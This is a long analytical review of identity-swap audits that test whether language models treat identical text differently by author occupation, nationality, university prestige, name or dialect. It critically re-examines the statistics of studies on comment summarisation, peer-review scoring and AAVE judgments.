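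If many summaries name the author's job, the job title itself could account for a good part of the "simpler language". The Flesch–Kincaid grade formula multiplies the average number of syllables per word by 11.8. "Financial analyst" has six syllables and "street vendor" has three, so replacing the first with the second once in a summary of N words lowers the grade by 11.8 × 3/N. The drop is 0.18 grades in a summary of 200 words, 0.35 in one of 100 words, and 0.71, the whole reported effect, in one of 50 words.

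The Claude results complicate this explanation. Adding a signature hardly changed the models' similarity scores (+0.002 for Opus and +0.005 for Sonnet), yet they showed the largest gap between vendor and analyst. If the scores hardly changed because the summaries seldom mention the author, a repeated job title cannot explain the gap. Both published examples come from Gemini models, so they do not show whether Claude's summaries mention the author.

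A researcher with the summaries could quickly measure how much the label alone lowers the score by replacing "financial analyst" with "street vendor" in the analysts' summaries and scoring them again. Deleting every mention of the commenter from both sets before scoring would show how much of the gap remains. Human readers could also list the arguments in each comment and count how many appear in each summary, which is closer to what an agency needs to know.

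### Names, race and gender

Kim and colleagues conclude that gender had no effect and that the apparent effects of race came from particular names. On an index combining all four outcomes, summaries for Thuy Kim, Minh Kim and Phuong Nguyen differed from the unsigned ones more than average, while those for Hung Nguyen were close to the average. Among the Black-sounding names, summaries for Darnell Washington differed more than average and those for Tamika Jefferson less. The researchers suggest that the model may associate "Washington" with the place or the historical figure. An audit with only one name for each racial group could have found an effect of race or none, depending on the name.

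They contrast this with occupation. To check how much the results depended on particular names, they gave each name its own term in the statistical model and recorded how far the other coefficients moved. The occupation coefficient moved by 0 percent, while some race and gender coefficients moved by far more, one by 3,000 percent. They infer that occupation had the same effect whichever name it appeared with.

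The 0 percent follows from the design. Every name appears equally often with both jobs, so terms for names cannot alter the average difference between the jobs. Suppose that changing the job from analyst to vendor lowers Mary Miller's similarity from 0.80 to 0.78 and leaves Hung Nguyen's at 0.70. The average effect is −0.01 with or without terms for the names, although only Mary Miller's similarity changed. Finding out whether the effect varies requires an interaction term. Kim and colleagues fitted one for race and occupation, and for similarity it was significant (p < 0.001). This is evidence that the occupation effect differs between groups of names, although they list it among the checks that confirm their result.

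The 3,000 percent figure is no more informative. Each name belongs to one racial group and one gender, so once every name has its own term, the software drops the redundant terms and the race coefficients compare individual names instead of groups. The coefficient labelled "Asian" becomes the difference between Thuy Kim and Susan Murphy. The coefficient with the largest percentage change went from −0.004 to −0.127 of a school grade, and the percentage is large only because the first number was so close to zero.

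Race was statistically significant for sentiment and length, and differences between individual names poorly explain those results. The statistical model detected no variation between names within groups on either outcome, and the race differences appeared in both dockets, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.048. Summaries for the Asian names were 0.034 more positive than those for the white names, and their length ratio was 0.006 lower. Both differences are tiny, though slightly larger than those for occupation. Neither recurred under the other two prompts, but 25 comments are too few to conclude much from that.

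The study used too few names to show much about how race or gender affects similarity. Summaries for the Asian names scored 0.015 lower than those for the white names, a larger gap than the one for occupation, but the overall test for race was not significant (p = 0.21). Among the white names, the estimated difference between women and men was −0.006, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.012, which includes a gender effect as large as the occupation effect. The interval for occupation is much narrower because the study compared both jobs under the same name, whereas race and gender can only be compared across the sixteen different names.

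The Bayes factors against race and gender effects, at less than one in ten million, overstate the evidence. The approximation used to calculate them penalises each extra term according to the number of summaries, over 46,000, even though only sixteen names signalled race. The pilot had used about 25 names for each combination of race, gender and education. Kim and colleagues cut this to two for each combination of race and gender so that they could include more comments, which made the findings on occupation more general but those on race less certain.

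### Writing quality and spelling mistakes

Summaries varied far more with a comment's quality than with its signature. Language models outside the main test rated each comment from 1 to 5 on content, organisation, language use, vocabulary and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). For each extra point in a comment's average rating, its summary was about 0.094 more similar to the original, nine times the occupation gap. This is only a correlation, and better comments may also differ in length and subject. A clear argument is also easier to summarise faithfully, whoever wrote it.

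Kim and colleagues tested the effect of spelling and grammar by experiment. They took 94 comments from the lower half of the quality ratings and added 2 to 2.5 mistakes per 100 words, such as "enviroment" or a missing "the". Similarity, sentiment and reading level barely changed. The change in length was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor of 1.33 was inconclusive.

The researchers find this cautiously reassuring for people who write in a hurry or whose first language is not English. The evidence is thin for the second group. The researchers put the error rate at about 4 per 100 words for native speakers and about 7 for second-language writers, so the test added far fewer errors than many second-language writers' letters would contain. It also did not change the writers' phrasing or style of argument.

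The occupation gap in similarity was wider for lower-quality comments, a finding Kim and colleagues call exploratory. A model could be relying more on the author's status when the argument is weak, as people sometimes do. But the pattern could also arise because summaries repeat the author's job title. If weaker comments tend to be shorter, their summaries may be shorter too, and a two-word title makes up a larger part of a short summary.

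### Differences between providers

All eight models summarized comments less faithfully when they were attributed to the vendor. The gap was largest for Anthropic's models, at about 1.3 percent, and smallest for Google's, at about 0.9 percent. The difference between providers was statistically significant (p = 0.017), though one of the two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave the least consistent results from run to run. The researchers argue that an agency choosing a model also unknowingly chooses how unequally to treat commenters.

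The ranking depends on the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most when measured against unsigned comments, losing an average of 0.080 in similarity, while the two Claude models lost nothing. On these figures, an agency would lean toward Google if it wanted vendors and analysts treated alike, and toward Anthropic if it wanted signatures to make no difference, though the case for Anthropic rests on averages.

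Other differences between models affect every commenter. *When Models Disagree* gave four models 1,260 comments on which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. Each model correctly identified support or opposition in an average of 93 to 96 percent of a sample that people had also labelled. But GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium into 137. One model could therefore give an argument its own heading while another included it in a broader category, and testing how accurately they identify support and opposition would not reveal the difference.

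### Status or familiarity

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the occupation effect. Models may have learned from their training text to associate high-status jobs with credible arguments. Alternatively, that text may contain more examples of financial analysts discussing regulation than of street vendors doing so. In that case, the model may write a more typical regulatory summary for a more typical commenter, without making any judgement about whom to believe.

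Both explanations predict a worse summary for the vendor, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them. *Whose voice counts* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) describes federal rulemaking as long dominated by well-resourced participants with specialised knowledge. If so, status and familiarity go together in the text that models learn from, and almost any pair of jobs from the top and bottom of the scale will differ in both.

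Separating the effects of status and familiarity would require jobs that rank high on one and low on the other. Concert pianists have high status but presumably write to agencies about fishing quotas less often than deckhands do. The pianist should get the more faithful summary if status drives the effect, and the deckhand should if familiarity does. With only two jobs, the study also cannot show whether the effect grows steadily with prestige or appears only for the lowest-status jobs, and the researchers recommend testing a range of occupations. Even then, the jobs may differ in the expertise they imply, since "financial analyst" may suggest more knowledge of what a rule would cost than "street vendor" does.

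The answer affects whether Fricker's term fits. A learned link between status and credibility resembles the prejudice she describes, at least in its effects. If the model instead writes less faithful summaries for unfamiliar kinds of commenter, the disadvantage would apply regardless of status, to concert pianists as well as vendors.

Kim and colleagues also consider why occupation would matter more than race or gender. Developers test and train their models heavily against racial and gender bias, while class seems to get less attention in their published evaluations. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the study's evidence that race and gender have no effect is weaker than the explanation requires.

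### One percent of a large docket

An average loss of 1 percent in similarity could come from slight rewording in every vendor's summary, with no argument lost, or from severe failures in a few summaries, so it does not measure the share of arguments omitted. If dismissing a comment lowers similarity by 0.71, as in the Federal Register case, then dismissing one vendor's letter in 69 and treating all the others perfectly would produce the same average.

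Slight rewording and dismissal have very different effects at scale. Eskandarian, Santana-Quintero and colleagues, in *AI-guided experimental summarization and sentiment analysis of Dockets*, note that some dockets at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can receive over 100,000 comments, and the EPA's Clean Power Plan drew over 4 million, according to Corcoran (2023). Suppose that 10,000 comments in a docket came from people in low-status jobs. Slightly rewording them would probably not change an official's decisions, but dismissing one in 69 would remove about 145 of them.

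That matters less if someone else made the same points. An objection that only one vendor raises is lost whenever the system drops that vendor's letter. If two vendors raise it and the system drops each letter independently with a probability of 1 in 69, it drops both about once in 4,700 cases. The omissions are probably not independent, though, because the same model processes both letters and both give the same job title.

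In the median case, the loss is small and the argument stays intact, which suggests that mild changes are common. That case, though, compares the summary of a vendor's comment with the summary of the same comment unsigned. The spread of vendor-analyst differences across comments would show how often serious changes occur, but the published results are mainly averages.

### Earlier claims and later models

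*When "Government-Approved" LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, an earlier workshop version of the research, made much stronger claims in its abstract. It described tests on 10,000 comments and reported that models used gendered language only for women, as in "She urges", and represented citizens at "less than half of parity" on an index the researchers had devised. The pilot that Kim and colleagues later reported used four comments, each with about 400 identities. Their main study found differences of around 1 percent in similarity. Its estimates deserve more trust than the abstract's because the study was preregistered and covered far more comments than the pilot.

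As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on newer models. Kim and colleagues left out reasoning models such as GPT-5, which write out intermediate steps before answering, because those models did not support the study's temperature setting of zero. A reasoning model's intermediate steps might identify a job title as irrelevant to the argument, or some of them might be about who the author is. *When Models Disagree* tested newer models on public comments but did not vary the commenters' identities.

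Working tools also differ from the set-up in the audit. The experimental FDA tool that Eskandarian and colleagues describe extracts comments, removes duplicates, summarises the rest and scores its sentiment. Each step could weaken or strengthen the effect of a signature. Some agencies can use versions of commercial models that run on government-only servers. Outside researchers cannot access these versions, so the agencies or their suppliers would have to run the identity swap.

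## Unequal scores for identical statements and manuscripts

Kim and colleagues had to infer a comment's weight from how closely its summary resembled it. Other auditors have asked models for a number, such as a mark out of 100 for a manuscript. Numbers are easier to compare across identities, and a system that ranks or filters contributions probably uses them. But a number reflects only what the model was asked to rate, which may not be credibility.

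### Statements attributed to people from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write and rate short statements on 24 contested topics, from mask-wearing to Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, in versions dating from November 2024 to January 2025. Each model wrote 50 statements per topic, giving the position it considered right, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated every statement under ten conditions. The prompt either named no source or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

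When the prompt named no source, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of a model that wrote statements with a model that rated them. Germani and Spitale see this as evidence against the idea that DeepSeek's models are pro-Chinese or that xAI's are libertarian. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was only 56 percent.

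Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered all four models' average ratings in Germani and Spitale's preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025). DeepSeek's average fell by 6.2 percentage points compared with unsigned statements. About half of that drop came from three topics (Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza), which supplied an eighth of the statements. On those three topics together, ratings fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant, although the smaller one for o3-mini was. A few very low ratings could have pulled down Mistral's average without much affecting the researchers' usual test, which compares the ranks of scores.

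DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the drop on Taiwan must have been about 51 points. DeepSeek's agreement with unsigned statements on Taiwan averaged about 79 percent, so it fell by roughly two thirds. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports a drop of "up to 75 percent", which presumably describes the worst-affected statements.

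Attributing a statement to a Chinese author made no visible difference on environmental topics. On healthcare, the models instead gave lower scores to statements attributed to Americans, and Grok 2 lowered them the most. The university's article also reports that the models scored statements attributed to humans higher than those attributed to other AI systems, but these differences were tiny. Mistral had the largest drop, scoring statements attributed to a language model 0.85 points lower than unsigned ones.

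### What an agreement score measures

The prompt told the model to "rate your agreement" with the text from 0 to 1 and give a very short explanation. In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the stated author was "a person" and at 0 when the stated author was a person from China. Its explanation for the zero was that a Chinese person would be expected to accept the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's rating of a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95 percent to 0 when the stated author was American, because the statement did not match the American system.

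Neither explanation involves doubt about the author's honesty or knowledge. Germani and Spitale argue that the models infer what view the author should hold and judge the statement against it. They call this a procedural shortcut rather than explicit xenophobia. If so, the low scores measure how unusual an opinion is for someone from the author's country. However, the abstract of the published paper, reprinted in the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, calls the scores the models' "own judgment of agreement".

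The results for statements attributed to DeepSeek itself support the explanation based on expected views. DeepSeek rated a statement on Taiwan written by Grok 2 at 50 percent when it was unsigned and at 0 when the prompt said that DeepSeek, "a LLM from China", had written it. An assumption that Chinese sources follow Beijing's line would produce that drop, while prejudice against Chinese people would not obviously do so.

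Credibility is about whether to take someone's word for something. A paragraph arguing that Taiwan should be independent gives its reasons, so a reader can agree or disagree without relying on the author. A more direct test of credibility would have the reader rate how likely statements are to be true when the reader cannot check them, such as a description of conditions in a clinic.

An aggregation system that used these agreement scores would still give less weight to some people's views, mainly those of people who disagree with their own government, such as a Chinese supporter of Taiwan's independence or an American supporter of public healthcare. If officials were collecting opinions to learn how much people disagree, the system would hide some of that disagreement.

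An audit could separate prejudice from expectation by naming Chinese authors for statements that support Beijing's position. Prejudice should lower the ratings, while a match with the expected view should raise them. Germani and Spitale's set probably contains few such statements, because the models wrote statements they endorsed. Hovland and Weiss avoided a similar problem in 1951 by writing one version for and one against each conclusion.

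Because unsigned statements already receive high ratings, the audit is also much better at detecting credibility deficits than credibility excesses. A statement that starts at 95 percent can gain only five points from a trusted source but can lose 95 from a distrusted one.

### Harvard, Stanford and two less famous universities

Scores for manuscripts come closer to measuring credibility, because reviewers have to trust authors' accounts of work they did not observe. Language models already influence these judgements. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that such models may have substantially modified up to 17 percent of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences.

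In their own audit, they credited each paper to an author at Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State University in Massachusetts or California State University, Stanislaus. Each famous university was paired with a less prestigious one in the same state to keep the region constant. They tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini between December 2024 and February 2025. As editor, the model scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As specialist reviewer, it scored the paper, wrote comments and recommended acceptance or rejection.

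The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities 1.0 percent lower when acting as editor and 0.6 percent lower when acting as reviewer. For a paper that would otherwise score 85, a 1 percent penalty is less than one point. The editor's penalty was 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in the biological sciences and 1.7 percent in the social sciences, and all three results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reviewer's penalty remained significant only in the physical sciences.

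Effects on rejection were weaker. As reviewer, the model recommended rejecting papers from the less prestigious universities 0.5 percentage points more often, with a p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold. The overall rejection rate was 6.7 percent. The largest estimate for a single field, 1.6 points in biology, was not significant even before correction.

As editor, the model rejected 10 percent of papers without review, all of them in biology, and the rate hardly changed with the author's identity. This could mean that the model rejected a single biology paper almost every time, regardless of author. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for manuscripts that are closer to rejection than these published papers were.

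These estimates are precise for the four universities in the audit. They are less informative about prestige in general, because a name such as "Stanislaus" could have associations unrelated to prestige, and the audit included only two universities in each prestige group.

### Naming an author at all

Howell and colleagues' main result compares papers with a named author to papers with none. When acting as reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 8.2 percent of unsigned papers. In the researchers' regression, naming an author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the overall rate.

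The result compares 80,000 signed responses with only 500 unsigned ones, 41 of which recommended rejection. If every response had the same chance of recommending rejection, the unsigned rate would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the effect. The published standard error of the effect is only 0.35. Howell and colleagues calculated it by grouping responses by author name, which puts all the unsigned responses in one group and so leaves out random variation in the unsigned rate.

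The effect may still be real. If nearly all the rejections came from one or two papers, the unsigned rate would vary less by chance. But the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests. The audit made 402,500 requests, so it could easily have included a few thousand more unsigned ones.

### Women at the less prestigious universities

Gender alone had little effect. As editor, the model scored women's papers 0.2 percent lower than men's, and as reviewer it showed no significant gender difference in scores or rejections. But the reviewer's gender gap depended on the university. Relative to men's, women's quality scores were 0.6 percent lower at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and their rejection rates were 1.6 percentage points higher. Both differences remained significant after correction.

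Across all four universities, the model recommended rejecting women's papers an average of 0.2 points less often than men's. The 1.6-point difference therefore implies that it recommended rejecting women's papers about 0.6 points more often than men's at the less prestigious universities and about 1.0 point less often at Harvard and Stanford. Neither gap was significant by itself after correction. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the gender gap changes with prestige, a pattern that an audit varying only gender would have missed. It does not establish that women at Bridgewater State or Stanislaus do worse than men there.

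To look for a cause, Howell and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent 8,000 CVs for the same names, fields and universities. The invented scholars at Harvard and Stanford had tenure far more often, and more publications and citations. Howell and colleagues suggest that similar assumptions about careers affect how GPT-4o-mini scores papers. However, in the CVs, 54.6 percent of men and only 31.1 percent of women had tenure, a much wider gap than in national data, yet gender barely affected the manuscript scores. A strong stereotype in the CVs therefore did not reliably predict a large effect on scores, and the CVs and scores also came from different models.

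### Economics and machine-learning papers

Two audits that Howell and colleagues cite also found that models favour prestigious institutions. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on economics papers. In a first experiment with anonymised papers, all four models gave higher scores to papers from higher-ranked journals, so the scores responded to the content.

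The second experiment attached names and affiliations to the papers. The names included real economists from a top-ten ranking, lower-ranked economists and invented people. Three of the models favoured well-known authors, and all four favoured prominent institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Using real names makes the test more realistic but its results harder to interpret, because a model may associate a famous economist with a particular subject as well as with high status.

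The abstract reports 330 papers and 8,910 evaluations, while the introduction describes 30 papers and 8,100 evaluations. The 330 may be 30 papers in eleven versions each, in which case the results depend on 30 independent texts.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe an experiment on human reviewers. In 2022, Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. The share recommending rejection was 22.6 percent among those who saw only the laureate's name, 48.2 percent among those who saw no names, and 65.4 percent among those who saw only the junior author's name. The 43-point gap between the two names is far larger than anything Howell and colleagues found. This does not show that status influences models less than people, because a Nobel laureate is a much stronger signal than a Harvard address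 and the human reviewers were split over the paper.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used 252 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. It credited each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities and compared every possible pair. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. On accepted papers, GPT-4o Mini rated the author from the highly ranked university higher in 15.3 percent of comparisons and the other author higher in 6.2 percent, and the rest were ties. The widest gap was on rejected papers with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, at 26.9 against 7.6 percent.

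The researchers matched the authors' names to each university's country, so a comparison between MIT and the University of Lagos in Nigeria changes prestige, country and name together. Howell and colleagues isolate prestige better by pairing universities within one state. Some of the reviews mention affiliation. Gemini flagged an affiliation with Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources, while another review called one with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

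The ratings sometimes changed which papers would get in. Of the 126 papers that had been rejected, QwQ-32B accepted 27 (21.4 percent) when their authors came from highly ranked universities and 22 (17.5 percent) when they came from lower-ranked ones. Of the 126 papers that had been accepted, it turned down 4 (3.2 percent) with the highly ranked universities and 10 (7.9 percent) with the lower-ranked ones. The affiliation therefore made a difference of about eleven papers out of 252.

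The direction of gender effects varied by model. Senior researchers usually scored higher than undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications in leading venues scored higher than those with none, although a publication record, unlike a name, may be relevant evidence.

### Papers whose authors the model recognises

An identity swap works only if the signature is the model's sole clue to who wrote a text. That condition failed for six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' audit, because GPT-4o-mini could name their real authors. Suppose a model associates a paper with a famous economist, but the prompt credits it to Darius Mosby of Bridgewater State, one of the audit's invented authors. The score might then depend on the economist's reputation, on Mosby's affiliation or on the mismatch between the two names, which could look like plagiarism. The economist's reputation would also affect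 the score of the unsigned version, which serves as the baseline.

The researchers therefore had to disguise the titles and abstracts as well as remove the names. Even then, a model that cannot identify the author may associate a method or dataset with well-funded laboratories.

Prominent people are also more likely to be recognised. Howell and colleagues found recognition especially for papers that had received media attention. Removing names from real submissions may therefore hide obscure authors but leave famous ones identifiable, which makes blinding a weaker remedy.

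The other two audits face the same risk. Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose recently published economics articles that they believed were not yet in the models' training data. But GPT-4o-mini recognised Howell and colleagues' papers even though those were also recently published, and economists often circulate working papers long before publication.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues state that all their models came out before the autumn 2024 ICLR submission deadline. However, two of the nine derive from DeepSeek R1, which came out in January 2025. ICLR posts submissions and reviews online, so models released after the deadline may have been trained on some of the papers and even their reviews.

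### Final ratings and token-level ratings

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' "hard" rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that appears when the program always picks the most probable token. For the "soft" rating, they keep the review comments that the model has just written and average the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability:

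soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10),

where P(r) is the probability that the model gives rating r after those comments.

Suppose a paper credited to a highly ranked university has a 10 percent chance of scoring 5, a 60 percent chance of scoring 6 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 8. Its soft rating is 6.5. If the same paper is credited to a lower-ranked university, the chances are 25, 60 and 15 percent, and the soft rating is 6.05. The hard rating is 6 in both cases, so an audit based only on the final answer would find no difference.

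On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's hard ratings favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3 percent of comparisons, while its soft ratings did so in 68.6 percent. The researchers suggest that training meant to reduce bias may keep a preference out of the final answer without removing it from the model.

Rounding alone could produce much of that increase. The researchers calculated soft ratings to two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. Ties become rare, and both groups of universities win more often. A better comparison looks only at untied pairs and asks how often the highly ranked university won. These are the results for accepted papers from the seven models with published soft ratings:

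| Model | Ties, hard | Ties, soft | Highly ranked share of untied pairs, hard | Highly ranked share of untied pairs, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 94% | 5% | 74% | 72% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 77% | 3% | 59% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 13% | 56% | 60% |
| Mistral Small | 81% | 5% | 72% | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 78% | 3% | 58% | 55% |
| QwQ 32B | 68% | 21% | 70% | 63% |
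| Llama 3.1 70B | 97% | 16% | 61% | 67% |

The preference is about as lopsided in the hard ratings as in the soft ones, and for five of the seven models it is slightly more lopsided. These figures give little reason to think that training suppressed the preference in the final answers. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that training.

Ministral 8B's soft ratings show a widespread lean toward highly ranked universities, while its hard ratings alone could suggest that affiliation matters in only about 6 percent of comparisons. Win rates do not show how large the lean is, because a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 2 both count as one win. The average difference in rating would be more informative.

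An audit of only the final answers can therefore miss an effect that rarely moves a score from one whole number to the next. If a journal takes a single whole-number rating for each paper, those ratings are enough to show how authors will be affected. But small differences can change the ranking if the journal averages several runs or uses probabilities to break ties.

Many commercial services do not provide the probabilities an auditor needs, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues report no soft ratings for GPT-4o Mini or Gemini. Auditors can get similar information by running the model many times with some randomness and averaging the answers. A finer scale, such as the 1 to 100 scale Howell and colleagues used, also helps.

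Token probabilities can also miss bias, because they measure the uncertainty left after the model has written its comments. If an affiliation changes those comments, it may determine the rating before the auditor measures the probabilities. This could be a particular problem for reasoning models, which write so much before they answer.

### The age of the models

All three peer-review audits tested GPT-4o-mini, so their agreement about affiliation comes partly from testing the same model. That model was more than two years old by October 2026. The other models in these audits and in Germani and Spitale's study came out between mid-2024 and early 2025.

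Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as simulated jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote each defendant's statement to fit that defendant's background, so the words changed along with the speaker. The experiment therefore cannot show whether newer models treat identical words differently depending on the speaker.

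## Names, job titles and dialect as signals of identity

An auditor can change only the signals of a writer's identity that the system receives, such as the job title "street vendor" or the name "Stanislaus". Each swap therefore measures the effect of a particular signal, and two signals of the same identity can have opposite effects. In one large audit, names common among Black Americans slightly raised a person's chance of being judged hireable, while a dialect that many Black Americans speak lowered it sharply.

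### What else a name or a job title conveys

A first name suggests ethnicity and gender, but also age and class, because fashions in names change and parents with different incomes and schooling tend to choose different ones. Suppose a model's scores don't depend on ethnicity but drop by 3 points when a name suggests poverty. If an auditor compares names typical of rich white families with names typical of poor Black families, the Black names will score 3 points lower and the model will look racially biased. Including names typical of rich and poor families in both groups would reveal the mistake.

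A job title has the same problem, since it implies expertise and income as well as status, and so does a university. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés that made the applicant an active member of the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, but acknowledge that a college may still signal prestige, region or academic focus. Their best evidence that the models were responding to race is that the gap between the colleges shrank when they neutralised the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from white applicants.

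### Names and dialect in one audit

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested names and dialect on the same models. Between January and March 2026, he collected about 4.15 million yes-or-no judgments from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The names experiment used 211 short self-introductions. One was a greeting with a name, followed by "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg inserted 200 first names, 40 each for white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab people. He asked 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable, intelligent or lazy, and told the models to answer yes if that was more likely than not.

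The dialect experiment used 35 pairs of texts, each with one version in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Törnberg produced the AAVE versions by applying nine documented features, such as using "ain't" and dropping "is" and "are". Fifteen pairs were introductions like those in the names experiment. The other twenty were angry or frustrated messages, which he used only when asking whether a text was toxic or angry. The prompts did not mention race or dialect.

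The table gives the difference in the share of yes answers, averaged over the 19 models.

| Judgment | Black names minus white names | AAVE minus Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +0.031 | −0.305 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | −0.148 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | −0.688 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | −0.774 |

Dialect affected hireability ratings about ten times as much as names did, and in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated the AAVE introductions less hireable, 14 of them significantly so after correction for multiple tests. All 19 also favoured Black names, but none significantly. If the four minority groups had equal shares of the test, each model judged about 750 pairs with a Black name, so the name gap of 0.031 is about 23 extra "yes" answers. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all read the same introductions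 and names, and any peculiarity in those could push every model the same way.

Törnberg chose the names that a separate language model associated most distinctively with each group, and some are peculiar. His Black women's names include Shaniqua but also Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone elderly, and his Arab names include Arlene and Rajesh. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among white people, and the selection excludes these by design. The results therefore describe the effect of a highly distinctive name and may not apply to the average Black writer.

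The dialect results for everything except toxicity and anger come from only 15 pairs of introductions. Each model answered each question roughly 500 times, but always using the same 30 texts. Törnberg's main statistical test correctly treats the data as 15 observations, and the gaps for professional tone and educated speaker are still significant in all 19 models. But the texts are short, similar and formulaic, so the results give little idea of how large the gap would be for a two-page letter by someone who speaks the dialect.

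The yes-or-no format can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose a model puts the chance that a text has a professional tone at 60 percent for every Standard American English version and 45 percent for every AAVE version. It will answer yes to all of the first group and no to all of the second, so a shift of 15 points produces a gap of −1. Llama 4 Maverick came close to this split, judging the tone professional in 93.7 percent of Standard American English cases and no AAVE cases.

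### Whether "sounds professional" means "is credible"

Törnberg argues that AAVE gives no linguistic basis for a lower rating on professional tone, and he is right that the dialect is as rule-governed as any other. But "professional" describes conventions as well as competence, and most American offices expect Standard American English in writing. A model that rates an AAVE text as less professional may be accurately predicting how an employer would see it, without giving less weight to the writer's claims. The convention may be unfair, but that is a separate problem from testimonial injustice.

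Other answers suggest that the largest gaps are partly about style. Models judged the AAVE writer an "educated speaker" 69 percentage points less often, but judged the writer to have attended university only 6 points less often. If the first question measured beliefs about schooling, the two gaps should be more alike. (The second may be small because the models seldom guessed that anyone had attended university, as the introductions avoid the subject.)

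Törnberg also asked whether the message was credible, which is closer to what identity-swap audits study. AAVE lowered the share of yes answers by 0.142, less than a fifth of the gap for professional tone, and 14 of the 19 models gave AAVE the lower rating. The penalty is still much larger than any that audits of manuscripts or comment summaries have found for a name or affiliation, although the scales differ. It is also unclear what a lower credibility rating means for a remark about quiet evenings at home.

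Names had almost no effect on judgments of credibility or trustworthiness. Törnberg lists 116 significant effects among the 2,964 combinations of model, question and minority group. None of them concerns the person's credibility. One model favoured Asian names when judging whether the message was credible, and one model marked down Hispanic names on trustworthiness.

A system could still give testimony less weight because of its style. If an agency ranked comments by how professional they sounded and officials read only the top of the list, people who write in AAVE would lose influence even if the model rated all their claims as true.

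### The matched-guise method

The dialect finding goes back to Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise test, which sociolinguists have used since 1960. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes it, participants hear the same passage in two accents, or "guises", and answer questions about the speakers. Since the passage is the same, any difference in the answers should reflect attitudes to the accent.

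According to Hofmann and colleagues, human listeners in one experiment found a Black speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when he used AAVE than when he used Standard American English.

To test a language model, Hofmann and colleagues put a text t into an unfinished sentence v(t), such as "a person who says t tends to be". They then read off

P(x | v(t); θ),

the probability that model θ continues with a word x, such as "lazy". They compared the probabilities after AAVE texts with those after Standard American English texts. If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the first and 1 percent after the second, it would associate the word more strongly with AAVE. Because small changes in the sentence can alter the probabilities, they used several versions of it.

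They ran the test with 2,019 AAVE tweets and their translations, then with 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not matched in meaning, and got similar results. The translations isolate the effect of dialect, while the unmatched tweets are closer to real use, where people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things.

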